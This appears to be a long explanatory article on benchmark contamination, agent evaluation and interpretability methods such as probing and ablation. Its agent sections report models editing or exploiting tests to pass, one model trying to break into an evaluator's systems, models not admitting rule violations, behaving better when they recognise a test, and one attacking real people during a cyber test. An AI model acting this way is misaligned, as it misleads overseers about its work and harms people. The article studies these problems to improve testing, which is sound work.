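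They checked the method against human graders on two difficult benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. As graders, recent models, even small ones, agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scores agreed much less with the human grades, and several of the tested models changed places in the rankings when they had to write their answers instead of choosing them.

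Removing the options also changes the task. A question such as "Which of these is a mammal?" has many right answers without the list, so a tester has to rewrite or discard it. Producing an answer is also usually harder than recognising one, for people as well as for models. Some of the drop in score would therefore occur even if the options had contained no cues, so the drop doesn't measure how much a model relied on them. The grading model might also introduce a new side channel by being too lenient with long, vague answers.

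### Keeping near-duplicates apart

Memorisation can help even when no test item appears in the training data, if the data contain something almost identical. The fix listed earlier for a chest X-ray classifier was to keep all of a patient's X-rays in either the training data or the test data. Keeping similar items together is harder for molecules, because similar ones can have different names and come from different laboratories.

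Programs that predict how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein are usually trained on PDBbind, a database of measured examples, and tested on a standard benchmark called CASF. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared the training and test examples by the protein, the drug molecule and how the two fit together. About half of the test examples had a close match in the training data. A program could do well on those by finding the match and repeating its value, without learning what makes molecules bind.

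The researchers removed the close matches from the training data, along with many near-duplicates within it, and retrained leading programs on the rest. The programs' scores on the unchanged test fell substantially. The researchers' own network kept a high score, which shows that the cleaned data were still enough to learn the task.

A program's score may fall after cleaning because the near-duplicates are gone or because it has fewer examples to learn from. A tester can separate these causes by training another copy on data with the same number of examples removed at random. If that copy scores as well as the program did before cleaning, the fall came from removing the near-duplicates.

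### The same competence or a harder test

Every rebuilt task raises the question of whether it still measures the same thing. If a model scores 90% on the old test and 80% on the new one, it may have lost a shortcut, or the new test may simply be harder. A reference group that can't use the shortcut helps to tell these apart:

excess drop = (model's old score − model's new score) − (reference's old score − reference's new score)

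If people score 96% on the old test and 93% on the new one, a model whose score drops 10 points has an excess drop of 10 − 3 = 7 points. This correction is rough, because people and models can find different things hard. Larger numbers may make little difference to a person with a calculator but cause a language model to make mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues chose new problems with answers about as large as GSM8k's.

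They also ran three checks on the finished set. First, they showed people four old problems and one new one and paid them for spotting the new one. People succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The new problems therefore looked much like the old ones, although problems that look alike can still differ in difficulty.

Next, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, which suggests that the new set was no harder. But with so few people, the test could have missed a modest difference in difficulty. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the data are compatible with an average of anywhere from about half a problem fewer on the new set to about one more.

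The third check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models whose training data predate GSM8k, so they can't have memorised it. They did about equally well on both sets. Such models are the right kind of reference, but these two are poor at arithmetic and solve very few problems in either set, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

If GSM1k had been much harder than GSM8k, strong models should have lost points on it too. Some did not, and some of Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better. Greater difficulty alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drops in the Phi and Mistral families.

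## Testing agents: leaked answers, graders, added software and signs of a test

A model can't recall the answer to a new question, but it may be able to look the answer up. An *agent* is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. With a multiple-choice question, the tester controls every word the model receives, but an agent gathers much of its information itself, so the tester also has to work out what information the agent could reach.

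The agent may also be able to access the program that grades its work, and details of the setting can reveal that the task is a test. Other software stores the model's notes and runs its tools, which makes it harder to tell how much of a score is due to the model itself.

### The repair in the project's history

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, consists of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts from a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent receives the report or request and the code from before the developers' fix, and must write its own fix. That fix must pass hidden tests. Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

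A score is meant to show that an agent can repair software using the report and the old code. But the developers' fix is public, and copies of it appear in several places, sometimes including the report itself. Researchers reviewed the successful repairs of an early agent built on GPT-4 and found that in about a third of them, the report or its comments contained the solution.

Another copy of the fix was in the projects' stored history. Programmers keep code in a *repository*, which saves every past version. Setting the files back to an earlier date doesn't necessarily delete the later versions, which include the fix. The SWE-bench team had written code to remove those versions, but it missed some. Team members called this a bug and patched it. They said it seemed to affect only recent models, which was partly why nobody had noticed it sooner. A side channel can therefore go unused until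 a more capable model finds it.

The same problem appeared in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises experiments by Zheng and colleagues, who found four routes to the answers, including the stored history and test files left on the agent's machine. In some runs, models produced a correct repair after hardly looking at the code. This is a useful warning sign because it shows in the record of the agent's actions even when the final repair looks normal.

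Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, replaced the code's history with a single snapshot before each run. It also blocked access to the internet, except for approved sites that distribute software packages. It then reran SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and it says the gap between the usual scores and those under these restrictions is growing.

Cursor's agents lost access to the answers and also to the old versions and online documentation that programmers legitimately consult, and either loss can cause such a gap. To separate the two causes, a tester could delete only the versions saved after the bug report, or apply the same restrictions to private projects, which have no public answer to find. Cursor prefers private projects for its own tests because agents can then use their tools as they would at work.

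### What a model knows before it opens a file

Deleting the history does not affect what a model remembers from training. In 2025 researchers tested for such memory by giving models the bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of the problems, without the code or a list of files, and asking which file needed fixing. The best accuracy was 76%, compared with 53% on reports from projects outside SWE-bench. On projects in other programming languages, such as C#, accuracy was up to 47 points lower.

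This is a partial-input test that withholds the code, but its chance level is hard to determine. Some reports name the faulty file or quote an error message that does. A model that knows how a popular project organises its code can also guess that a bug in usernames is in the login files, as an experienced contributor could. The 53% is a rough estimate of how often models can find the file by such means. The remaining 23 points suggest that models remember SWE-bench's own problems, though the files in the other projects may simply have been harder to guess.

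*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) makes the test more informative by revealing each report gradually. Human experts divide the report into pieces, from broad to specific, and the model first sees only the problem's identification number and a few pieces. The researchers record whether it can recall the affected files, the logic of the repair, or the actual code and tests. Exact code recalled from a vague hint is much better evidence of memorisation than a file name, because the code would be harder to infer.

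Neither test shows how much a model uses its memory once it has the code.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from the original benchmark, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that many of the remaining problems had faulty tests and that models had seen some of the solutions in training.

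The company audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description had left out.

Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them from the description and the code, the highest possible score without outside information would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room for real improvement. The limit is approximate, because an agent might guess a required name and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

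GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote from memory that the setting might have been added in version 4.1 of the software. It also wrote that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. An expert user might also know the release notes, but that knowledge is a side channel if the score is meant to measure whether a model can work out the repair from the report and the old code.

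To look for memorisation more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the official fixes, so it could recognise recalled details, but it could also have revealed them in its questions. A separate model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. In the most convincing example, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's text and official fix when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced fixes from short hints.

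These results show that some solutions were in the training data, but not how many points they added to any model's score. That uncertainty is a good reason to stop using a benchmark on which the leading models differ by a few points. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, so its grading was unreliable even though it had less contamination.

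### Answers found during the search

Agents that search the web can find the test itself online, a problem known as *search-time contamination*. In 2025 researchers at Scale AI tested search agents on three benchmarks of difficult factual and scientific questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the benchmark's data, including the right answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data sets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

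A 15-point drop on 3% of the questions lowers the overall score by less than half a point. But blocking one site removes access to only one copy of the answers. People also discuss well-known benchmark questions on forums and in papers, and the share of leaked questions can grow as a benchmark ages.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts leaks by what the agent finds: a search result with only a benchmark's name, a page with context about the question, or a page with both the question and the answer. Finding the answer alongside the question makes the item useless as a test of research. A benchmark's name reveals much less, but the agent can learn from it that its question comes from a test.

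Testers can search the record of visited pages for all three, then rerun the affected questions with only those pages blocked. This interferes less with ordinary research than cutting off the internet.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

A coding agent usually runs tests to check its work. If it can read or edit the tests that determine its score, it may pass them without doing the task. A high score on ordinary problems doesn't show whether this happened, because a correct program would pass too.

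*ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates a conflict between the tests and the *specification*, the description of what the program should do. Suppose the specification implies that a function should return 4 for the input 2. In the "one-off" version of the benchmark, a single test requires 5 instead. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and a duplicate requires 5. A program that follows the specification must fail at least one test, so the ideal score is zero.

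On problems adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. The 54% rate is better evidence of exploitation, because an agent could pass a one-off problem by deciding that the test, not the specification, showed what the user wanted, as programmers sometimes do. No ordinary function can return both 4 and 5 for the same input, so passing a conflicting problem requires interfering with the test in some way.

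Hiding the tests nearly eliminated this behaviour, but it also removed feedback that a programmer would normally have. Giving the agent read-only access to the tests preserves more of that feedback but closes only some of the routes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated network. AISI accidentally misconfigured one of these tests so that it had no solution, and the model under test tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems instead. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model in its analysis broke the rules of these tests at least some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable.

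AISI used another model to look for violations in the records, and treats the counts as minimums because that model misses some. Asking the tested models could not replace this search, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the violations either.

The newest models may exploit graders less, at least in tests designed to catch them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a set of tasks with deliberate temptations, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. These tasks differ from ImpossibleBench's, so the rates don't show how much has changed since GPT-5. Fable 5.2 also exploited a scoring weakness in a benchmark task that had no deliberate temptation. Peralice describes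 the research as tentative and says it took a couple of days.

A grader can also accept poor work when the agent wasn't trying to disguise it. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked maintainers of open-source projects to review agents' fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and found that many were not good enough to add to the project. The maintainers also reviewed the original human fixes. Reviewers reject some good work too, so the rejection rate for human fixes shows how much of the agents' rejection rate is due to strict reviewing.

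SWE-bench Verified's tests therefore reject some correct repairs and accept some that the maintainers would not use. These errors partly cancel in the total score, so the total can look more reliable than the individual results are.

### The model and the software around it

An agent's score also depends on its *harness*, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it sees again later. The effect can be very large, as it is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions.

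ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, compares two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. The model can also run at different reasoning settings, which control how much it reasons before acting.

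| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting hardly affected the model's performance with OpenAI's features but affected it greatly on the standard harness, although the model did better there with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. On the standard harness, Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

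The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% to the harness. One argument for this view is that the model was the same in both runs, so the software must have caused the difference. The standard harness also provides all the information needed to solve the games. ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve them with that harness, and a common harness allows fair comparisons between companies.

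OpenAI takes the other view, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents 99.9% as the model's own result. The best argument for this is that the added software contains no information about the games. It gives the model back its own earlier reasoning, much as a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a few moves ago. On this view, the standard harness lowers the score to 62.7% by removing earlier reasoning that the model can normally use.

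The added memory doesn't count as a side channel here, because it doesn't bring in the answer from outside the model's own work. A harness with hints about particular games would be a side channel, as Bench2Drive's route-following controller was.

But a score of 99.9% still measures the model and its memory together. This higher score is the relevant one for judging whether GPT-6 Astra can learn unfamiliar games when used as its developer intended, while the standard score is the one to use for claims that it learns them better than another company's model under equal conditions.

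The choice of harness can change which model comes first. ARC Prize's results page gives GPT-6.2 Astra 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. On the standard harness, Mowshowitz reports 79% for Fable 5.2, nearly nine points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. To learn what the software contributes, a tester should run several models with several harnesses, because a tester can't tell from a single pair of scores whether a feature helps models in general or suits one of them.

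ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run programs. For one maze game, the model built a route finder, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. It wrote these tools itself, so it deserves credit for them. But the people in ARC Prize's human tests had no such help, and ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

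### Behaviour that depends on recognising a test

Safety tests are meant to measure whether a model behaves well in ordinary use, for instance by obeying a restriction that gets in the way of its task. A model may recognise that it is in a test from signs such as an unrealistic story, a suspiciously convenient temptation or a file named after a benchmark. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. If it improves the model's behaviour, the result won't carry over to situations without those signs.

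Evaluation awareness is now very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure, described in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Investigators examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%.

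Even the stricter measure leaves out what cheema most wants to know, which is whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, and by how much. The 96% figure reveals still less about behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of all runs and recognises the test in 96% of them. Two very different models fit those numbers:

| | Misbehaves when aware (96% of runs) | Misbehaves when unaware (4% of runs) | Overall |
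|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour doesn't depend on awareness | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Behaviour depends on awareness | 0% | 50% | 2% |

The second model would be dangerous in use, but its test score is the same as the first's. Sorting the existing runs by awareness may not distinguish the two models. In 1,000 runs, only 40 would be in the unaware group, and those may involve different tasks from the rest. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The tester needs to change the model's awareness while keeping the task the same.

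Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI models, did this with OpenAI in 2025. Hobbhahn reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert harmful behaviour became more common when the researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and less common when they added it. The change in both directions is good evidence that the behaviour depends on this awareness, because simply disrupting the model would be unlikely to make it behave better.

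Anthropic has made similar changes inside its models, beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Hobbhahn describes how suppressing activity related to tests made that model mention tests less and misbehave more. A later *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a new model, also covers random changes, which serve as a control for the effect of disturbing the model at all. According to the passage quoted in Ivanov's forum thread, suppressing one pattern of activity linked to testing moderately increased misbehaviour, while random changes had much smaller effects. The altered model still misbehaved less than an unaltered Sonnet 4.5.

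### Telling a model that it is being tested

Outsiders who can't alter a model's internal activity can still vary the signs of a test in its prompt. Peralice took a task on which two versions of Claude Fable often cheated and added one line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% but had little or no effect on Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%.

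By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found at OpenAI that all six models they studied did worse in tests than in real use. They compared similar decisions that agents made in each setting after meeting a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

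The two researchers then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the test's real purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

This may explain why peralice's single line had such an effect on Fable 5.2. The line included both the mention of a benchmark and the statement that it measured behaviour, which comes close to giving away the purpose. A tester could check this by adding a line of the same length about a benchmark that measures speed. If cheating fell just as much, the mention of a test would be responsible, and if cheating stayed the same or rose, the stated purpose would be responsible.

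Models may also say that a situation is a test without acting on that belief. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

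If the belief had held the model back in real situations, the model should not have attacked in those cases. The researchers therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said the situation was a simulation. The same caution applies to good behaviour, since a model that mentions a test and then obeys the rules might have obeyed them anyway.

Another approach is to make the test more like ordinary use, so that the model has fewer signs of a test to recognise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation" among its methods. The tester takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes details that identify the users, and has the new model continue them. This works well for conversations because the text up to that point is real. An agent also needs email accounts, files and websites that respond to what it does. The tester has to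 simulate those, and an unconvincing response can reveal that it is a test.

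## Probing and switching off parts inside the network

Anthropic suppressed a model's internal activity related to tests, which closed a channel inside the model without changing the prompt. Anyone with access to a network's internals can try this with other kinds of information. They need to find out whether the network represents the information and whether its behaviour depends on it.

A network converts its input into long lists of numbers called *activations*, which change from layer to layer. A language model has one list for each word, or piece of a word, at each layer.

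### What a probe can read

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from these activations. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. The tester runs the model on sentences in which linguists have labeled every word as a noun, a verb and so on, and stores the activations. The probe learns to predict the labels from the activations, while the language model stays unchanged. The tester then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

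A probe can label parts of speech accurately even if the model hasn't worked out the grammar, because the knowledge of grammar could be in the probe itself. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can tell which word it has been given could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" is an article.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. In their *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeps it wherever it appears. If "dog" happens to get the label for past-tense verbs, it is a past-tense verb in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with English, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its label. The measure is

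selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Researchers tried several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The simplest was a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the activations. Others had an extra layer of artificial neurons between the activations and the output.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
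| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Extra layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Extra layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 neurons learned the nonsense labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the extra layer to 10 neurons lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points and raised selectivity to 16.6.

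Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, which had led researchers to think that the first layer represented parts of speech better. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer may have scored higher only because it is closer to the input and makes individual words easier to identify.

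A positive selectivity does not by itself show that a network has learned the competence being tested. Hewitt and Liang also probed a network with random, untrained weights that received ELMo's representations of single words. This network had learned nothing about how words combine, yet a linear probe scored 96.3% on it, with a selectivity of 20.6. ELMo's selectivity was 26.0, only 5.4 points higher.

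*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also argues that success on random labels comes partly from the network, whereas the control task attributes it entirely to the probe. The labels depend on the word's identity, which the activations encode. The paper's own probe scored 74.48% on random labels, making it the least selective in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite.

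Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe. Newer work designs the control around the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying part of a model's internal state from its step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so they were using information besides position.

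### Erasing what a probe can read

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it. Similarly, Gichoya's study showed that race could be predicted from X-rays, but this did not establish that networks trained to diagnose disease use it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a piece of information by erasing it and observing the model's behaviour. They trained a linear probe to read a property from the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They then removed the directions in the activations that the probe relied on and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the altered activations.

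Removing anything from a network may damage it, so the researchers also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words predicted after random removal | Words predicted after erasing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
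| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but erasing that information did not hurt performance. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random removal. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure, though six is a small sample.

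The last row shows the limits of the method. To erase grammatical relations, the researchers had to remove 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations. Removing that many random directions also wrecked the model, so the result is weak evidence about grammar.

The phrase-boundary result comes from trials in which BERT could see the word it was predicting, which is why it was right 94% of the time. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was 57.7%. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random removal. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to infer a hidden word. It may also use them in earlier layers, which this experiment left intact.

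*LEACE* (2023) made the erasure far more precise. It proves that linear classifiers can't beat a constant guess at a property if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, which LEACE does with the smallest possible change. For example, activations might consist of two numbers that average (3, 1) for nouns and (1, 1) for verbs. If the classes are equally common and the numbers vary equally and independently, LEACE only has to set the first number to its overall average of 2, so (4, 5) becomes (2, 5). When the numbers are correlated, LEACE first rescales them to remove the correlation, then reverses the rescaling afterwards.

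Repeating the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with LEACE changed the result. LEACE removed 17 dimensions from a layer, while the older method removed 360. The damage peaked at layer 6 with the older method, but with LEACE it was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. Much of the earlier effect probably came from removing information other than part of speech.

LEACE is gentle enough to apply at every layer of a large model. Using it to erase part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal left it at 0.69, so the model clearly relies on that information. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a program that predicts from word frequency alone. A tester with only the cruder method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part-of-speech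 information.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so later layers, which are not linear, may still recover the erased information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee also applies to the data as a whole, not to each group within it. For example, suppose that along some direction female nurses score one point higher than male nurses, and female surgeons score one point lower than male surgeons. If the four groups are equally large, women and men have the same average score and LEACE removes nothing, but anyone who knows a person's profession can still tell their gender from the score.

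A similar effect may explain a result in the *LEACE* paper. Erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies reduced a classifier's gender gap in recognising professions from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158.

### Switching off a component

*Component ablation* starts from a part of the network, whatever that part does, whereas erasure starts from a named property and needs labelled examples of it. Large language models contain *attention heads*, which move information between words, and *MLP layers*, which process each word separately. Each head and layer adds its output to a running total, which the model converts into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next word.

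To switch off a component, the tester has to replace its output with something else. The usual replacements are zeros (*zero ablation*), the component's average output (*mean ablation*) and its output on another, randomly chosen input (*resample ablation*).

*Activation patching* replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another input, which the tester chooses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with landmarks. The tester runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's output, then inserts that output while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are. This is a conflict test inside the network, since the inserted output comes from the Paris prompt while the current prompt implies Rome.

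The value that replaces a component's output can itself disrupt the model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two effects. *Deletion* is the loss of the component's information about this input, which is what the tester wants to measure. *Spoofing* is the effect of false information in the replacement. A value taken from another sentence may make the model treat the input as that sentence. Zero may be a value the component never produces, so later layers receive a combination of values that never occurred in training.

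Li and Janson replace the part's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so the deletion is complete. If another constant does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of what the standard methods had measured was therefore spoofing. The ranking of components also changed. A patch that swaps only the names is a reasonable standard for this task, and its ranking correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation but at only 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation.

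Optimal ablation takes more computation, because the tester must search for a constant for every component. It can also miss an important component. If a component gives the same output on every test sentence, that output is the best constant, so the measured damage is zero even if the model would fail without the component. Even with the best constant, the replacement effect may still be above zero.

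### When later layers make up the loss

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measurements on 1,209 factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The first was how much a layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's chosen word. The second was how far that logit falls when the tester replaces the layer's output and lets all later layers respond.

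The fall was usually smaller than the direct contribution, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers, which would make the fall larger. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers normally suppress the leading word, and they suppressed it less once an earlier layer had stopped promoting it. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the loss, so a layer that directly contributed 10 points would appear to contribute about 3.

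Researchers had already seen backup heads, which take over when other attention heads are switched off, in GPT-2 Small. They suspected the cause was *dropout*, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, which ruled it out as the general explanation. They called the behaviour self-repair and tentatively suggested that training itself might sometimes break components and so favour networks that tolerate the damage.

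In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some later components always oppose an earlier one, in proportion to its signal. Ablating the earlier component removes that signal, which weakens the opposition. In their account, the later components seem to repair the damage only because they are opposing less.

To test this they needed to turn a signal down gradually. They gave four language models pairs of statements that differed in one fact, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. For any value *v* that a tester puts into such a neuron, they define a dose

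λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on this one. A dose of 1 is normal operation, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m = 4. For the true statement Δ = 2 − 6 = −4, and zero ablation gives a dose of

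2 × (4 − 0) / (−4) = −2

Setting the neuron to zero therefore signals "false" twice as strongly as the false statement does. For the false statement, Δ is +4 and the dose is +2, so the same ablation *strengthens* the correct signal. A tester who assumes zero means "off" would misread both results. Mean ablation gives a dose closer to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 on individual pairs.

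Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component supported the right verdict at each dose, and found that the contribution followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the earlier neuron, and γ is the strength of the link. With own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5, the component contributes −2 in normal operation and −0.5 once the signal is gone. The component follows the same linear formula in both cases, even though the change looks like compensation for the lost signal.

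Of the 81 components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope of contribution against dose, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two new doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on only after damage would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

This is good evidence for one kind of task, in which the model gives a one-word true-or-false verdict. The researchers also picked components whose effect on the vocabulary was easy to read. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and nobody has repeated the experiment on the model that McGrath and colleagues used. Even with these limits, a small drop after ablation is poor evidence that a component does little.

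### Patches that open an unused path

The opposite error is to find an effect in a place the network doesn't use. This can happen when testers patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of its whole output. They patch one direction because a component usually carries several kinds of information at once. To choose it, they often use an optimiser to find the direction whose patch changes the answer most.

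Makelov and colleagues showed how such a search can go wrong. To patch from run A into run B along a direction **v** of length 1, the tester calculates

patched B = B + (p_A − p_B) **v**

where p_A and p_B are the amounts of **v** in the two activations. Suppose a component has two activations. The first differs between the runs, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second could change the answer but is normally 0. Let A = (2, 0) and B = (−2, 0), and let **v** point halfway between the two axes, so that **v** = (1, 1)/√2. Then p_A = √2 and p_B = −√2, and

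patched B = (−2, 0) + 2√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 2)

The second activation is now 2, although it was 0 in both runs, and the answer changes. The patch used a difference in the first activation, which doesn't affect the answer, to change the second, which does. Patching the whole component would have turned B into (2, 0) and left the answer unchanged.

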